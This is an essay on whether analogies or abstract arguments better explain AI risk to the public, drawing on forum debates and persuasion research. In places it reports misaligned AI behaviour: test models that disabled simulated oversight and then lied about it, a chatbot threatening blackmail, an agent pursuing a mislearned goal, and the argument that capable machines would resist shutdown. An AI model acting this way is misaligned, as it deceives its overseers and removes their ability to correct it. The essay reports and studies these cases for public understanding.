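# Analogies and abstract arguments in explaining AI risk to the public

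## What counts as an analogy, an abstract argument and a concrete example

People explaining to the public why advanced AI might be dangerous often compare it to nuclear weapons or an alien species arriving on Earth, or compare humans to gorillas, whose survival depends on human decisions. Some of them think only comparisons reach the public, because few listeners respond to abstract reasoning. Others think comparisons leave people with a false picture and should be replaced with direct argument. Both groups often use "analogy", "example" and "story" interchangeably, which makes it hard to say what evidence would resolve the disagreement.

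The case for worry is fairly short. AI researchers have long aimed to build systems that match or exceed people across most kinds of work. Developers cannot fully predict or control what a system learns to do in training, so it may pursue something they did not intend. Researchers call such a system misaligned. If it is capable enough, it might also hide what it was doing or resist being switched off, which would make the mistake hard to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this outcome "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. If the loss is severe and permanent, or ends in human extinction, it counts as an existential risk.

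The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, treats the likelihood and timing of a real loss of control as uncertain. It describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* pointed to AI systems using limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios, but classed this as evidence about component abilities, not about a capacity to cause full loss of control.

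### One argument told twice

Part of this case has been published both with and without a comparison. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the version without one in *If We Succeed* (2022). He argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that humans therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. This argument is abstract because it starts from general premises (roughly, that the more capable party controls the less capable party's fate), and a listener can follow it without picturing anything in particular.

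An analogy is a comparison that carries a conclusion from a familiar case (the source) to a less familiar one (the target) because the two share relations. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) observed that humans have cleverer brains than gorillas, so the gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In the same way, the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine superintelligence. Here the source is humans and gorillas, and the target is AI and humans. For the analogy to work, AI has to stand in the same relation to humans as humans do to gorillas, but the members of each pair don't need to look alike.

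The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out such arguments in three lines, which the gorilla case fits easily:

1. The relation between humans and gorillas resembles the relation between future AI and humans: one side is far more intelligent.
2. The gorillas' fate depends on what humans do.
3. Therefore the humans' fate would depend on what AI does.

The first two lines don't guarantee the third, and how strongly they support it varies greatly between analogies. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. The encyclopedia places an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785 at the other extreme. Reid pointed out that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, but these similarities, though real, give very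 little support to his conclusion that the planets might be inhabited.

The gorilla argument has no shared equations behind it, so it depends on whether greater intelligence would give AI control over humans, as it gave humans control over gorillas. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known differences between two cases the "negative analogy", and Bostrom himself pointed out the most obvious one here, which is that humans get to make the first move. Unlike gorillas, who did not design humans, people will design AI and may be able to set the starting conditions in their own favour. Judging whether this difference is large enough to defeat the argument requires knowledge about AI rather than gorillas.

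The abstract version also needs evidence for its opening premise, that intelligence gives power. Russell points to the human position among other species, which is roughly the same evidence the gorilla analogy draws on. The advantage of the abstract version is that it states the premise openly, so a listener can reject it without first having to work out what it is, as they would with the gorilla version.

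### Metaphors, reference classes, examples and stories

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, often without spelling out the comparison. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) lists the psychologist Dedre Gentner's stock example, "time is a commodity", among the uses of analogy in persuasion. Bostrom writes of an "intelligence explosion" and asks how one could achieve a "controlled detonation". These phrases leave open which properties of explosions carry over, which might be the speed, the destruction, the impossibility of stopping halfway, or all of these. A metaphor becomes an analogy once a speaker spells out what corresponds to what and draws a conclusion from it.

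A reference class, unlike an analogy, is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell collects sceptical arguments he has heard, and two of them show the contrast. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so superhuman AI is no cause for worry. That is an analogy with a single source. The other is that machines have never killed millions of humans, so it cannot happen. This treats all past machines as a reference class and infers a probability of zero from their record. Russell thinks neither argument deserves much of a reply. The gorilla comparison would not do any better as an estimate of probability, though, since it is also a single case. To turn it into a reference class, someone would have to collect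 other occasions on which a more capable party met a less capable one, including those that went well for the weaker side, and count how often each outcome occurred.

A concrete example is a particular case that a listener can picture. It can be the source of an analogy, but it also has other uses. In the same article, Russell responds to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" is also meaningless, yet that doesn't protect chimpanzees from people. Here the chimpanzee is mostly a counterexample. This single case is enough to show that one party can dominate another without beating it on every dimension, but showing that AI probably will dominate people takes much more.

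A narrative is a message told as events happening to someone over time. *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling* describes a narrative as having a character who experiences events, often overcoming conflict. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* adds a personal voice and an order based on time or cause and effect, in contrast to a bullet-pointed list. "Chimpanzees raised at home can injure their owners" is a concrete example. An account of one family, from the infant chimpanzee's arrival to the attack, is a narrative. An account of an engineer who slowly discovers what her company's AI system has been doing is also a narrative, but it contains no analogy.

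### Two distinctions that often merge

A concrete example can be about AI itself, so it doesn't have to be an analogy. One argument for analogies is that the public needs them because most people find abstract reasoning hard. The premise may well be true, but it shows only that people need something concrete.

This mistake is easy to make because analogies usually involve something concrete. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) defines the source of an analogy as typically "the more familiar or concrete domain". But Gentner also stresses that analogies can capture abstract parallels between situations with few or no concrete similarities. A message can therefore be concrete or abstract, and separately it can be literal (making its point about AI itself) or analogical (making its point through something else). Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of message.

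| | Literal: about AI itself | Analogical: by way of something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Concrete** | A chatbot told a user that it could blackmail him or her | A chimpanzee raised at home can turn on its owners when it is grown |
| **Abstract** | Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off | Training may go the way of natural selection, which favoured offspring and produced people who want other things |

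The chatbot is a real case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an early version of a leading chatbot occasionally produced threatening messages, including one that a user reported as "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". No one had intended this. The report also says it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse, so a concrete, literal example is not necessarily strong evidence for the larger claim.

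In the chimpanzee analogy, the listener pictures a charming infant that is raised with care but remains a different kind of animal and may one day maul the people who raised it. The intended lesson is that an AI's good early behaviour and its trainer's good intentions do not guarantee that it will behave well once it is more powerful.

Russell's shutdown argument starts from a machine that pursues whatever objective people gave it. If someone switches the machine off, it will fail at that objective, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will foresee this and act to prevent it. The argument does not assume that the machine fears death or wants to live. It is abstract because it holds whatever the objective is, and literal because every step is about the machine itself.

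The comparison with natural selection is the hardest of the four to classify. Under natural selection, traits spread when they lead to more surviving offspring, yet people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Similarly, developers who select an AI system for scoring well on some measure may get a system that pursues something else. This is an analogy, but its source is a process spread over thousands of generations, which nobody can picture as they can a chimpanzee. A speaker can make it more concrete by describing one couple who use contraception, so abstractness is a matter of degree.

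These distinctions matter when interpreting experiments. Suppose researchers show some people the chimpanzee analogy and others the shutdown argument, and the analogy persuades more of them. The messages differ in concreteness, in the use of an analogy and in the point they make, so the result would not show which difference caused the effect. A cleaner test would keep the point the same and vary only concreteness or the use of analogy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A dog that keeps running to the cupboard where its treats used to be is an equally concrete analogy that makes nearly the same point. Comparing the coin example with the dog analogy would test the effect of analogy, while comparing it with the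 bare statement that a system can learn the wrong lesson from its training would test the effect of concreteness. A finding about one effect would not establish the other, and research on narrative establishes neither, since a story can be literal or analogical.

### How researchers test messages

In a randomised message test, researchers randomly assign people to different messages, or to a control text on another subject, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than luck would explain, the message is the likely cause. For example, in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, researchers assigned 51,224 people from 60 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a passage from a literary text. Participants then rated four statements about climate change from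 0 to 100, gave their views on nine policies, and could choose to do a tedious number-screening task linked to tree planting.

An effect size is a standard measure of how much a message persuaded people, given either as a correlation (r) or as a difference in standard deviations (d). *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing a message, such as whether to use a narrative. The average difference for a choice was typically an r of about 0.10. With two groups of equal size, that is a d of about 0.2, so the average person who saw the better version would score above roughly 58% of those who saw the other. The 95% prediction intervals, which show where a new study's result would probably fall, included both positive and negative values, so the form that does better on average may do worse in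 a particular case. These figures compare one message with another, so both messages may still have persuaded people a good deal more than no message would have.

The choice of what to measure also matters, because changing a belief, winning support for a policy and getting someone to act are separate outcomes. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* gives a reason for measuring each: belief tends to come before intentions and policy support, public support is the best predictor that a policy will pass, and dealing with the problem takes real effort from people. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* covers 59,440 participants in 63 countries, and the most effective intervention depended on the outcome. Making climate change feel less distant raised belief most, by 2.3%, while writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6%.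 Stirring up negative emotion raised willingness to share information by 12.1%. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. The gains came largely from people who were not climate sceptics to begin with. A test of AI messages that measured only worry would miss such differences. Even a single message can have opposite effects on different outcomes. In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, an appeal to work together made people more willing to post about climate change but less willing to do the tree-planting task.

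## The argument over whether AI risk needs analogies

Much of the argument over these comparisons took place on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where people worried about AI risk talk to each other and to their critics. The participants argued mostly from experience and intuition, but they made fairly clear which factual claims they disagreed about, and experiments can check several of those.

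### Barnett's case against relying on analogies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and that speakers often intend them as arguments. In one of his ten examples, Russell compared building superhuman AI to inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves. In others, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared AI to nuclear weapons, and the researcher Joe Carlsmith compared it to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out. The podcast host Rob Wiblin compared predicting AI to predicting how octopuses will behave when only their ancestor, the sea snail, exists to study. Barnett grants that such comparisons can convey something useful. But he objects that listeners learn almost nothing from them about how real AI systems work, while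 getting the impression that the speaker has a model of how those systems will behave.

Barnett's main example is the chimpanzee raised at home, an analogy that Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, used in a conversation with Wiblin. He asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepts that the analogy shows that misalignment is logically possible, but not that it shows misalignment is likely. A speaker who picks the chimpanzee because it is frightening has already assumed the conclusion.

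One commenter on LessWrong answered that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and each one took a long time. Barnett replied that researchers don't routinely breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for the behaviour they want, so training is more like breeding dogs than taking an animal from the wild. Both points are reasonable, but the disagreement is about whether selection during training reliably produces the disposition that developers select for, and no further fact about chimpanzees or dogs would settle it. That supports Barnett's view of what the argument should rest on. Still, they reached the right question within a couple of comments by comparing animals, and another participant, RobertM, defended analogies for this reason, saying that they convey a lot of information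 in a few words and so expose disagreements quickly.

Barnett objects in the same way to the comparison with natural selection. People who use it often point out that humans evolved in one environment and behave differently in the modern one, as an AI system might behave differently after its release. Barnett cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks this misdescribes the human case because people learn throughout their lives. Someone born today is a new system trained on different experiences, rather than one that trained in the ancestral environment and then moved. A difference in behavior between two systems with different training is little evidence of what one system will do when its surroundings change. Barnett suggests that learning within a single human lifetime would be at least as natural a comparison. A defender of the comparison with natural selection replied that genes stay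 fixed after birth, much as an AI model's parameters mostly stay fixed after its main training, and that those genes came largely from older and more stable environments.

Barnett also worries that analogies frequently "plant a detailed-yet-false picture" in people's minds, whatever the speaker intended. He thinks the word "alien" suggests a being with no history in common with humans, none of their concepts and, because of Hollywood, a fixation on some goal such as extermination. Much of this picture is disputable for current AI systems, which learn from human writing. Another commenter argued that people can imagine friendly aliens as easily as hostile ones, so the comparison mainly conveys that nobody knows what is coming. He thought a comparison with today's chatbots might be more dangerous, because it encourages people to assume that current patterns will continue. Barnett admitted that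 he could hardly prove what goes on in other people's minds, and his critic had no better evidence.

Barnett's own position is milder than his advice to "largely stop relying on analogies" makes it sound. In a footnote he separates three uses:

| Use of the analogy | What Barnett allows |
|---|---|
| Explaining a new concept | Often good as explanation, generally bad as argument |
| Evoking a picture, or conveying how the speaker sees the problem | Fine as illustration or storytelling, generally bad as argument |
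| Giving an example from a reference class | A weak argument, until someone searches for all the relevant cases and works out a base rate |

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred across the whole reference class, so anyone who uses chimpanzees to estimate one has to count dogs too. The first two rows matter more for public communication, and they allow considerable use of analogies. Barnett does not object to using a chimpanzee to explain what misalignment means and then arguing on other grounds that it is likely.

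### Barak's objections, metaphor by metaphor

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, had made a related case in June 2023 in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*. He uses "metaphor" broadly enough to cover analogies. Barnett mostly lists alarming comparisons, but Barak also criticizes dismissive ones, which shows that both sides have the problem.

Barak's clearest case is the "stochastic parrot", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined for language models. It means that a model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Barak agrees that training rewards something like parroting, because the model learns to predict the next piece of text. He then compares two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. By his rough calculation, the larger version had about a 17.7% chance of guessing the next piece of text, against 14% for the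 smaller one, so it was only slightly better at parroting. Yet it was 94.2% accurate at subtracting three-digit numbers, against 9.2% for the smaller one. The parrot analogy therefore describes the training correctly but gives a poor idea of what the model can do.

One alarming comparison Barak considers is the genie that grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. He thinks this describes a familiar problem in machine learning, where a system pursues a stand-in for the real objective too hard, and he points to known remedies such as stopping the training early. He objects more to the conclusion than to the comparison, so someone who doubts that those remedies will work on far more capable systems can still use the analogy.

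Barak objects to calling AI a "new species" because he doubts that most powerful AI systems will resemble individual creatures with their own goals, though he has no doubt that somebody will eventually build one that does. He also dislikes the suggestion that a bigger "brain" determines who dominates, because he expects humans and AI to have different mixtures of skills for an extended period. Russell's reply to Kevin Kelly is that one party can dominate another without beating it on every dimension, but this doesn't address Barak's narrower claim that the uneven period could last a long time.

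Barak likes the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He thinks it gives a good intuition for the scenario it describes, but that the scenario is unlikely. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by dropping analogies, because the paperclip story is about an AI and is therefore a literal message in the sense used here. If it leaves people with an exaggerated sense of how likely that outcome is, the cause is the vivid scenario, since the story doesn't compare AI to anything else.

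Barak worries most about the phrase "AI is like X" in articles for general readers, because he thinks it can easily confuse or mislead them. He prefers "This aspect of AI is like X", or a sentence that limits the comparison to certain systems used in a certain way.

### The claim that the public needs them

The most direct reply came from Chris Leong, in a comment on Barnett's post on the EA Forum. He accepted that analogies carry risks but thought people needed them in order to persuade. His reasoning, with the missing step filled in, runs as follows:

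1. Strong abstract thinkers are common on the forum and rare elsewhere.
2. Most people need something concrete to latch onto.
3. Only analogies can supply it, or at least nothing else supplies it as well. (Leong doesn't state this.)
4. Therefore anyone who gives up analogies loses most of the audience.

Leong offered no evidence about how rare abstract thinkers are, which is a question for experiments on reasoning styles. Even if he is right, his conclusion depends on the unstated step, which is doubtful because the coin-collecting agent and the chatbot that threatened a user are both concrete, and neither involves a comparison. Barnett's own list of ten examples unintentionally includes another concrete case, though a fictional one. He had listed a remark by a forum user called skluug that AI risk is like *Terminator*. In the comments, skluug answered that this was hardly an analogy, because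 the film is literally about an AI going rogue.

Leong could repair the argument by pointing out that the worry is about systems far more capable than any that exist, so no real incident can show what people fear. Real incidents show smaller failures in weaker systems. A listener who hears about the coin still has to reason from there to a loss of control, and most people supposedly find that abstract step hard. A speaker can help with an invented story about a future AI or a comparison such as the gorillas. The public would then need analogies only if incidents and invented stories work less well. That may be true, but it is a claim about how three kinds of message compare in effect, and the fact that people like concrete things doesn't establish it.

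Another defence of analogies is that listeners usually already have a comparison in mind. Leong observed that many people think of AI as a child and assume that it will turn out well if its makers copy good parenting, while many others think of it as a tool. He values the chimpanzee comparison because it shows that appearances can deceive. Another participant argued that someone who thinks of AI as basically human won't learn much from just being told that it isn't, and that a strange comparison can weaken the familiar one. A third agreed but pointed out that "AIs are like aliens" then creates the same problem. I find this defence more persuasive than the argument that abstract thinkers are rare, partly because it explains why even people who are good at abstract reasoning might need an analogy.

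The two camps also disagree about which audience analogies are more likely to mislead. Skluug thinks analogies are good for mass communication and poor for deep understanding, while Barak worries more about general readers than about specialists. Both could be right, since lay listeners may gain the most from a comparison and also be the least able to correct it afterwards.

### The challenge to write a message without one

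Barnett's post included a deliberately evocative picture of the future he expects. In it, AIs are "born directly into our society", people shape them to fill human roles, and the AIs work alongside and befriend hundreds of millions of people. On LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis objected that this passage makes readers think of human children, and so of growing up slowly and mostly safely, without using the word "children". He thought this was worse than an open comparison, which readers can see and attack. Barnett replied that he had set the passage apart as a picture, and he added a paragraph saying explicitly that it was not an argument.

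Ruthenis then asked Barnett for an argument about AI risk that was entirely free of analogies, and also short, clear and evocative enough to work on people who know nothing about the field. Ruthenis suspected that no message could meet all of these conditions. Barnett didn't offer one. He said he hoped to present a detailed model of the problem before long, but shouldn't have to do so just to make a narrow point about analogies. Ruthenis conceded that a critic needn't supply a replacement, but said that supplying one would prove Barnett wasn't demanding the impossible. Barnett is right that his criticism doesn't depend on having a replacement, but Ruthenis's question still matters in practice to someone who has to explain AI risk to a town meeting next week.

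Two existing texts come close to an answer. One is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023 with signatures from many leading AI researchers and company heads. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is clear and doesn't use analogies to animals or genies, but it would lose most of its vividness without the mention of pandemics and nuclear war. Readers who take that mention as a ranking learn only how serious the signatories think the risk is. Some may also infer that AI would spread like a virus, or that governments could control it by treaty as they control warheads, which are analogies the statement neither makes nor rules out. Even with the comparison, the statement gives no reason to think that AI could cause extinction,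 so it isn't the argument that Ruthenis asked for.

*Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, a LessWrong post, gives reasons for the risk in a template for conversations with less technical people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) The template opens with the question of why something smarter than us wouldn't become our overlord, followed by the prediction that AI will treat us as we treat the species we have accidentally eliminated. The writer notes that one can stop there with some listeners. A little later, the template describes AI as "more like a new species" than a tool.

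Without the lines about species, the template still makes the case that developers are going to build AI smarter than people, that it will outsmart us and do what it wants, and that nobody knows how to make sure it wants good things. A few metaphors remain, such as "overlord", but the argument doesn't depend on them. So a message can be short and clear without a working analogy, as Russell's shutdown argument also is. It is harder to say whether such a message is evocative enough. The writer reports that the template has worked in conversation, but only with the right emotional tone, and offers it with low certainty. We can't tell from this whether the species comparison, the plain argument or the patient manner persuaded anyone. The template also cites GPT-4's exam results as a sign of progress, and literal examples like this go out of date in a way that a comparison with gorillas doesn't.

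### Whether anyone can think without analogies

Several participants thought Barnett was asking for something impossible. One cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that nobody can think without analogy. Another pointed to the field's own vocabulary, in which "neural networks" have little resemblance to brains and "reward" has little to do with its ordinary meaning. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in the comments on Barnett's post that the AI systems in question don't exist yet, so Barnett's alternative is also a set of expectations about the future. Barnett had called his picture a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Manheim called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and thought Barnett's description hid the reasoning behind it.

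Manheim has a point about evidence, since a literal forecast needs as much support as a comparison does. Hofstadter's claim helps the defenders of analogy less than they suppose. If every thought is an analogy, then so are both the chimpanzee and the shutdown argument, and the word no longer distinguishes the kinds of argument in dispute. One LessWrong commenter offered a more useful standard, saying that he could restate each of his own comparisons literally, in something close to computer code, and so used them only as shorthand. "Reward" easily meets this standard, because an engineer can say exactly which number the training process increases. The chimpanzee comparison meets it only if the speaker can explain what in an AI's training would leave it with dangerous tendencies.

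### The comparison with biological risk

Manheim did not accept every analogy, and in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* he criticised one that has influenced policy. He argued that pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, while AI could also do harm through insecure computers, infrastructure, courts and political systems, few of which were built to withstand such an attack. Health agencies know who should receive reports of an outbreak, laboratories have decades of practice in preventing accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. AI had no equivalents when Manheim wrote, and he estimated that a few thousand people at most were working on its risks. Researchers who handle pathogens also have a personal reason to follow safety rules, because an accident could kill them, whereas many AI researchers opposed having such rules at all.

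Some commenters disputed the facts. One said that pathogens can attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that immunologists would call their field well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have accepted, though expensive, ways to find out whether something works, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

A commenter named Steve thought it was confused to ask whether AI and pathogens are more alike than different, because the answer depends on the topic. He and Manheim, he said, are extremely similar in a conversation about anatomy but probably not in one about favourite films. Manheim answered that in practice people do make the loose, general comparison and reason badly from it. He accepted some narrower comparisons, for instance that AI could proliferate as nuclear weapons did, or that countries may pursue it, like biological weapons,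 because it seems powerful and they overlook the danger of losing control. He rejected the bare claim that AI poses uncontrollable risks "like pathogens do". Steve welcomed the softer titles that Manheim offered, such as "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk", but he also objected to the post's thesis that the differences are "more compelling" than the similarities.

Their exchange did not settle what to tell beginners. One commenter said that a quick comparison was the fastest way he had found to inform a total amateur, and guessed that its first four words could convey about 30% of the case for AI risk. Manheim thought that experts could make such comparisons carefully, but that people addressing the general public should stop making them. The 30% estimate counts only what the listener correctly picks up, while Manheim's concern is whatever else the listener picks up.

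### Proposed remedies

Leong's remedy is to pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain why the first fits better, or where AI falls between the two. He limits this to longer texts, which rules out most speeches and interviews. A speaker can also follow the rule and still choose a rival that is easy to beat. In the conversation where Cotra described the chimpanzee, she and Wiblin also discussed the alternative that AI is a tool like Google Maps, and Leong praised them for it. Barnett called that alternative a weak opponent because informed optimists don't think of AI that way.

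Barak's narrower wording, "this aspect of AI is like X", adds only a few words, and a commenter on Barnett's post similarly proposed judging an analogy by the specific point it supports. A general hedge, such as Russell's remark that AI is only "sort of like" an alien species, doesn't tell listeners what to be careful about. Wiblin's octopus analogy is clearer because the sea snail shows that the point is the difficulty of predicting a later system from an earlier one. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a collection of such comparisons on the EA Forum, adds that noting a shared property often achieves little, while an analogy that leads to a surprising conclusion can be useful.

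Another commenter suggested treating analogies as weak evidence, ranked below detailed models and reference classes. He added that the line between an analogy and a reference class is blurry, and that the more easily opponents can answer one case with another, the less a set of cases deserves to count as a reference class. This is sensible advice for people who argue about AI for a living, but it helps lay listeners much less, because someone who has heard only the chimpanzee analogy has no detailed model to weigh it against.

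### Four claims that experiments can test

Defenders of analogies mostly make claims about persuasion, while critics mostly make claims about understanding and trust. Both could be right, in which case a communicator would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to reach more people. The dispute is over four claims that researchers can test separately.

1. **Analogies persuade lay people more than literal messages do.** As with the coin and the dog, a fair test needs a literal message that is equally concrete and makes the same point.

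2. **The advantage is larger for people less given to abstract reasoning.** Leong's argument predicts this. If analogies help everybody about equally, the rarity of abstract thinkers gives no special reason to use them. Researchers can check by measuring how much participants enjoy effortful thinking, or how readily they question a quick intuitive answer, before showing them the messages.

3. **Analogies leave false beliefs.** Barnett, Barak and Manheim all rely on some form of this. To test it, researchers have to ask about things that the speaker never claimed, such as whether an AI would feel anger or want territory, and compare the answers with those of people who read a literal message.

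4. **Analogies cost the speaker credibility.** A listener who thinks of the golden retriever unprompted may conclude that the speaker is careless or manipulative, and critics have also objected to the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Testing this means asking people how competent and honest the speaker seems, ideally both before and after they hear a rebuttal.

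## How an analogy changes what a listener believes

Psychologists have studied analogies mostly by watching people solve puzzles and learn science. Their best-known theory, structure mapping, describes how listeners interpret a comparison and suggests why the same comparison might both inform and mislead them.

### Structure mapping

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, asked why some differences between two things spoil an analogy while others don't matter. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Nobody objects that the two differ in size, and it wouldn't strengthen the analogy to learn that both tend to be cylindrical. Counting shared features therefore can't explain why the analogy works. Gentner divided what people know about a situation into three kinds:

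- **Attributes** describe one thing: the sun is yellow.
- **Relations** connect two or more things: the planet revolves around the sun.
- **Higher-order relations** connect whole statements: the sun's pull on the planet *causes* the planet to revolve around it.

Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system matches the nucleus to the sun and the electrons to the planets, drops the objects' attributes and tries to keep the relations between them. Some relations don't carry over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass forms a system with force, distance and motion in which a change to one affects the others. Temperature isn't part of that system. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations "systematicity".

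Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) cite evidence that adults tend to keep relations and leave out attributes when they interpret analogies. Adults also judge an analogy more apt and more sound when its two sides share a connected system of relations. But a person can find an analogy apt and still doubt its conclusion.

Gentner's 2025 review sets out the process in stages, which come to four steps if drawing inferences counts separately:

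1. **Recall.** The listener brings the source to mind. Even when a speaker names it, the listener has to supply most of what they know about it.
2. **Alignment.** The listener works out what corresponds to what, by looking for relations that match.
3. **Inference.** If the source has a connected part with no counterpart yet in the target, the listener fills the gap with a guess.
4. **Checking.** The listener asks whether the correspondences are consistent, whether the guess contradicts anything they know about the target and, if they have a goal, whether it is relevant.

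### Russell's aliens, mapped

Time's *Stuart Russell*, a profile of the computer scientist, retells a comparison from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity sends back an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

The aliens correspond to future superhuman AI, their email corresponds to researchers' forecasts that such AI is coming, and the automatic reply corresponds to humanity's failure to prepare. The higher-order relation connecting them is that ignoring the message is reckless because a far more capable party is coming and there is time to prepare. A listener who would think it reckless to ignore the aliens is supposed to apply the same judgement to AI. Russell's point is about human negligence, and the emails don't specify what the aliens will do when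 they arrive.

Keynes's terms help to sort what carries over. Besides the negative analogy (the known differences), he named a positive analogy (the known similarities) and a neutral one, made up of things that are true of the source but that nobody yet knows to be true or false of the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines these terms with a two-column table from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who set the source beside the target row by row. Sorted in this way, the alien comparison looks roughly like this:

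| | The aliens | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | They are far more capable than humans | So is the superhuman AI that Russell is discussing |
| **Positive** | They give notice decades ahead | Researchers have long said that they aim to build it |
| **Negative** | They are coming whatever humans do | Humans are building it and could change course |
| **Negative** | They have no history in common with humans | Current systems learn from human writing |
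| **Neutral** | They act together, on a plan of their own | Unknown |
| **Neutral** | Humans could not make them leave | Unknown, and central to the dispute |

The features that belong in the positive analogy can change over time. Humanity's failure to prepare was one of them when Russell wrote the book, but in 2023, after more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, he told Time that "humanity returned to the office".

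The neutral rows matter most for persuasion, because anything new a listener learns about AI from the comparison comes from them. They are also where the listener is most likely to go wrong, since guesses about them are supported only by the likeness.

The table omits hostile intent because Russell's aliens never express any. Listeners may still assume it because of films, or warnings such as the physicist Stephen Hawking's. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalls that Hawking said in 2010 that a more advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy us, and that he later expressed a similar fear about AI. The words "Be warned" in the aliens' email may also encourage this assumption. They don't appear in a milder version that Russell, Hawking and two other physicists published in The Independent in 2014, in which the aliens say only that they will arrive in a few decades and humanity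 offers to leave the lights on.

Structure mapping explains why hostility might carry over when green skin would not. Skin colour is an attribute, so listeners drop it. Hostility is a relation between the aliens and us, and it fits easily into a causal chain in which they want the planet, so they attack, so we die. The aliens' separate history can join the chain as the reason they don't care about us. A listener who links all this together has a more connected system than the one Russell offered, and Gentner's principle makes a more connected system more attractive to carry over. This gives some theoretical support to Barnett's worry about false pictures. But it is only a prediction, and a listener who imagines friendly aliens would build a different chain.

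The checking step should catch such mistakes, but it depends on what the listener knows about the target. A listener who knows that chatbots learn from human writing can immediately reject the idea of a separate history, while one who knows nothing about how AI systems learn has no fact to check it against.

Science-Education-Research's *Beware of phantom metaphors* addresses this problem by advising science teachers to state explicitly which structural features carry over and to explore the differences that could mislead. A speaker using Russell's emails could follow this advice by explaining that the aliens stand for how capable AI may become and how little we have prepared, that they are not evidence about whether AI will be hostile, and that AI, unlike aliens, is made by people. This takes less than half a minute, so it is feasible even in an interview.

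### The fortress and the tumour

In the best-known experiments on whether people can use an analogy, Gick and Holyoak (*Analogical Problem Solving*, 1980) gave University of Michigan students a medical puzzle. A patient will die unless doctors destroy a stomach tumour, and they can't operate. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

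Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that only a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together. The table gives the share of students who then thought of the converging rays, counting partial answers.

| How students met the fortress story | Without the story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
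|---|---|---|---|
| In a booklet they could look back at | 8% | not tested | 76% |
| Memorised along with two irrelevant stories | not tested | 20% | 92% |
| Memorised alone | 10% | 41%, or 35% if they had already tried the puzzle | 76% by the end |

The second row comes from only 27 students, but the gap is very large. Poor memory doesn't explain it, because students with and without the hint recalled about the same amount of the story. Of the 15 who got no hint, 12 said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint made students significantly better at giving the analogous solution.

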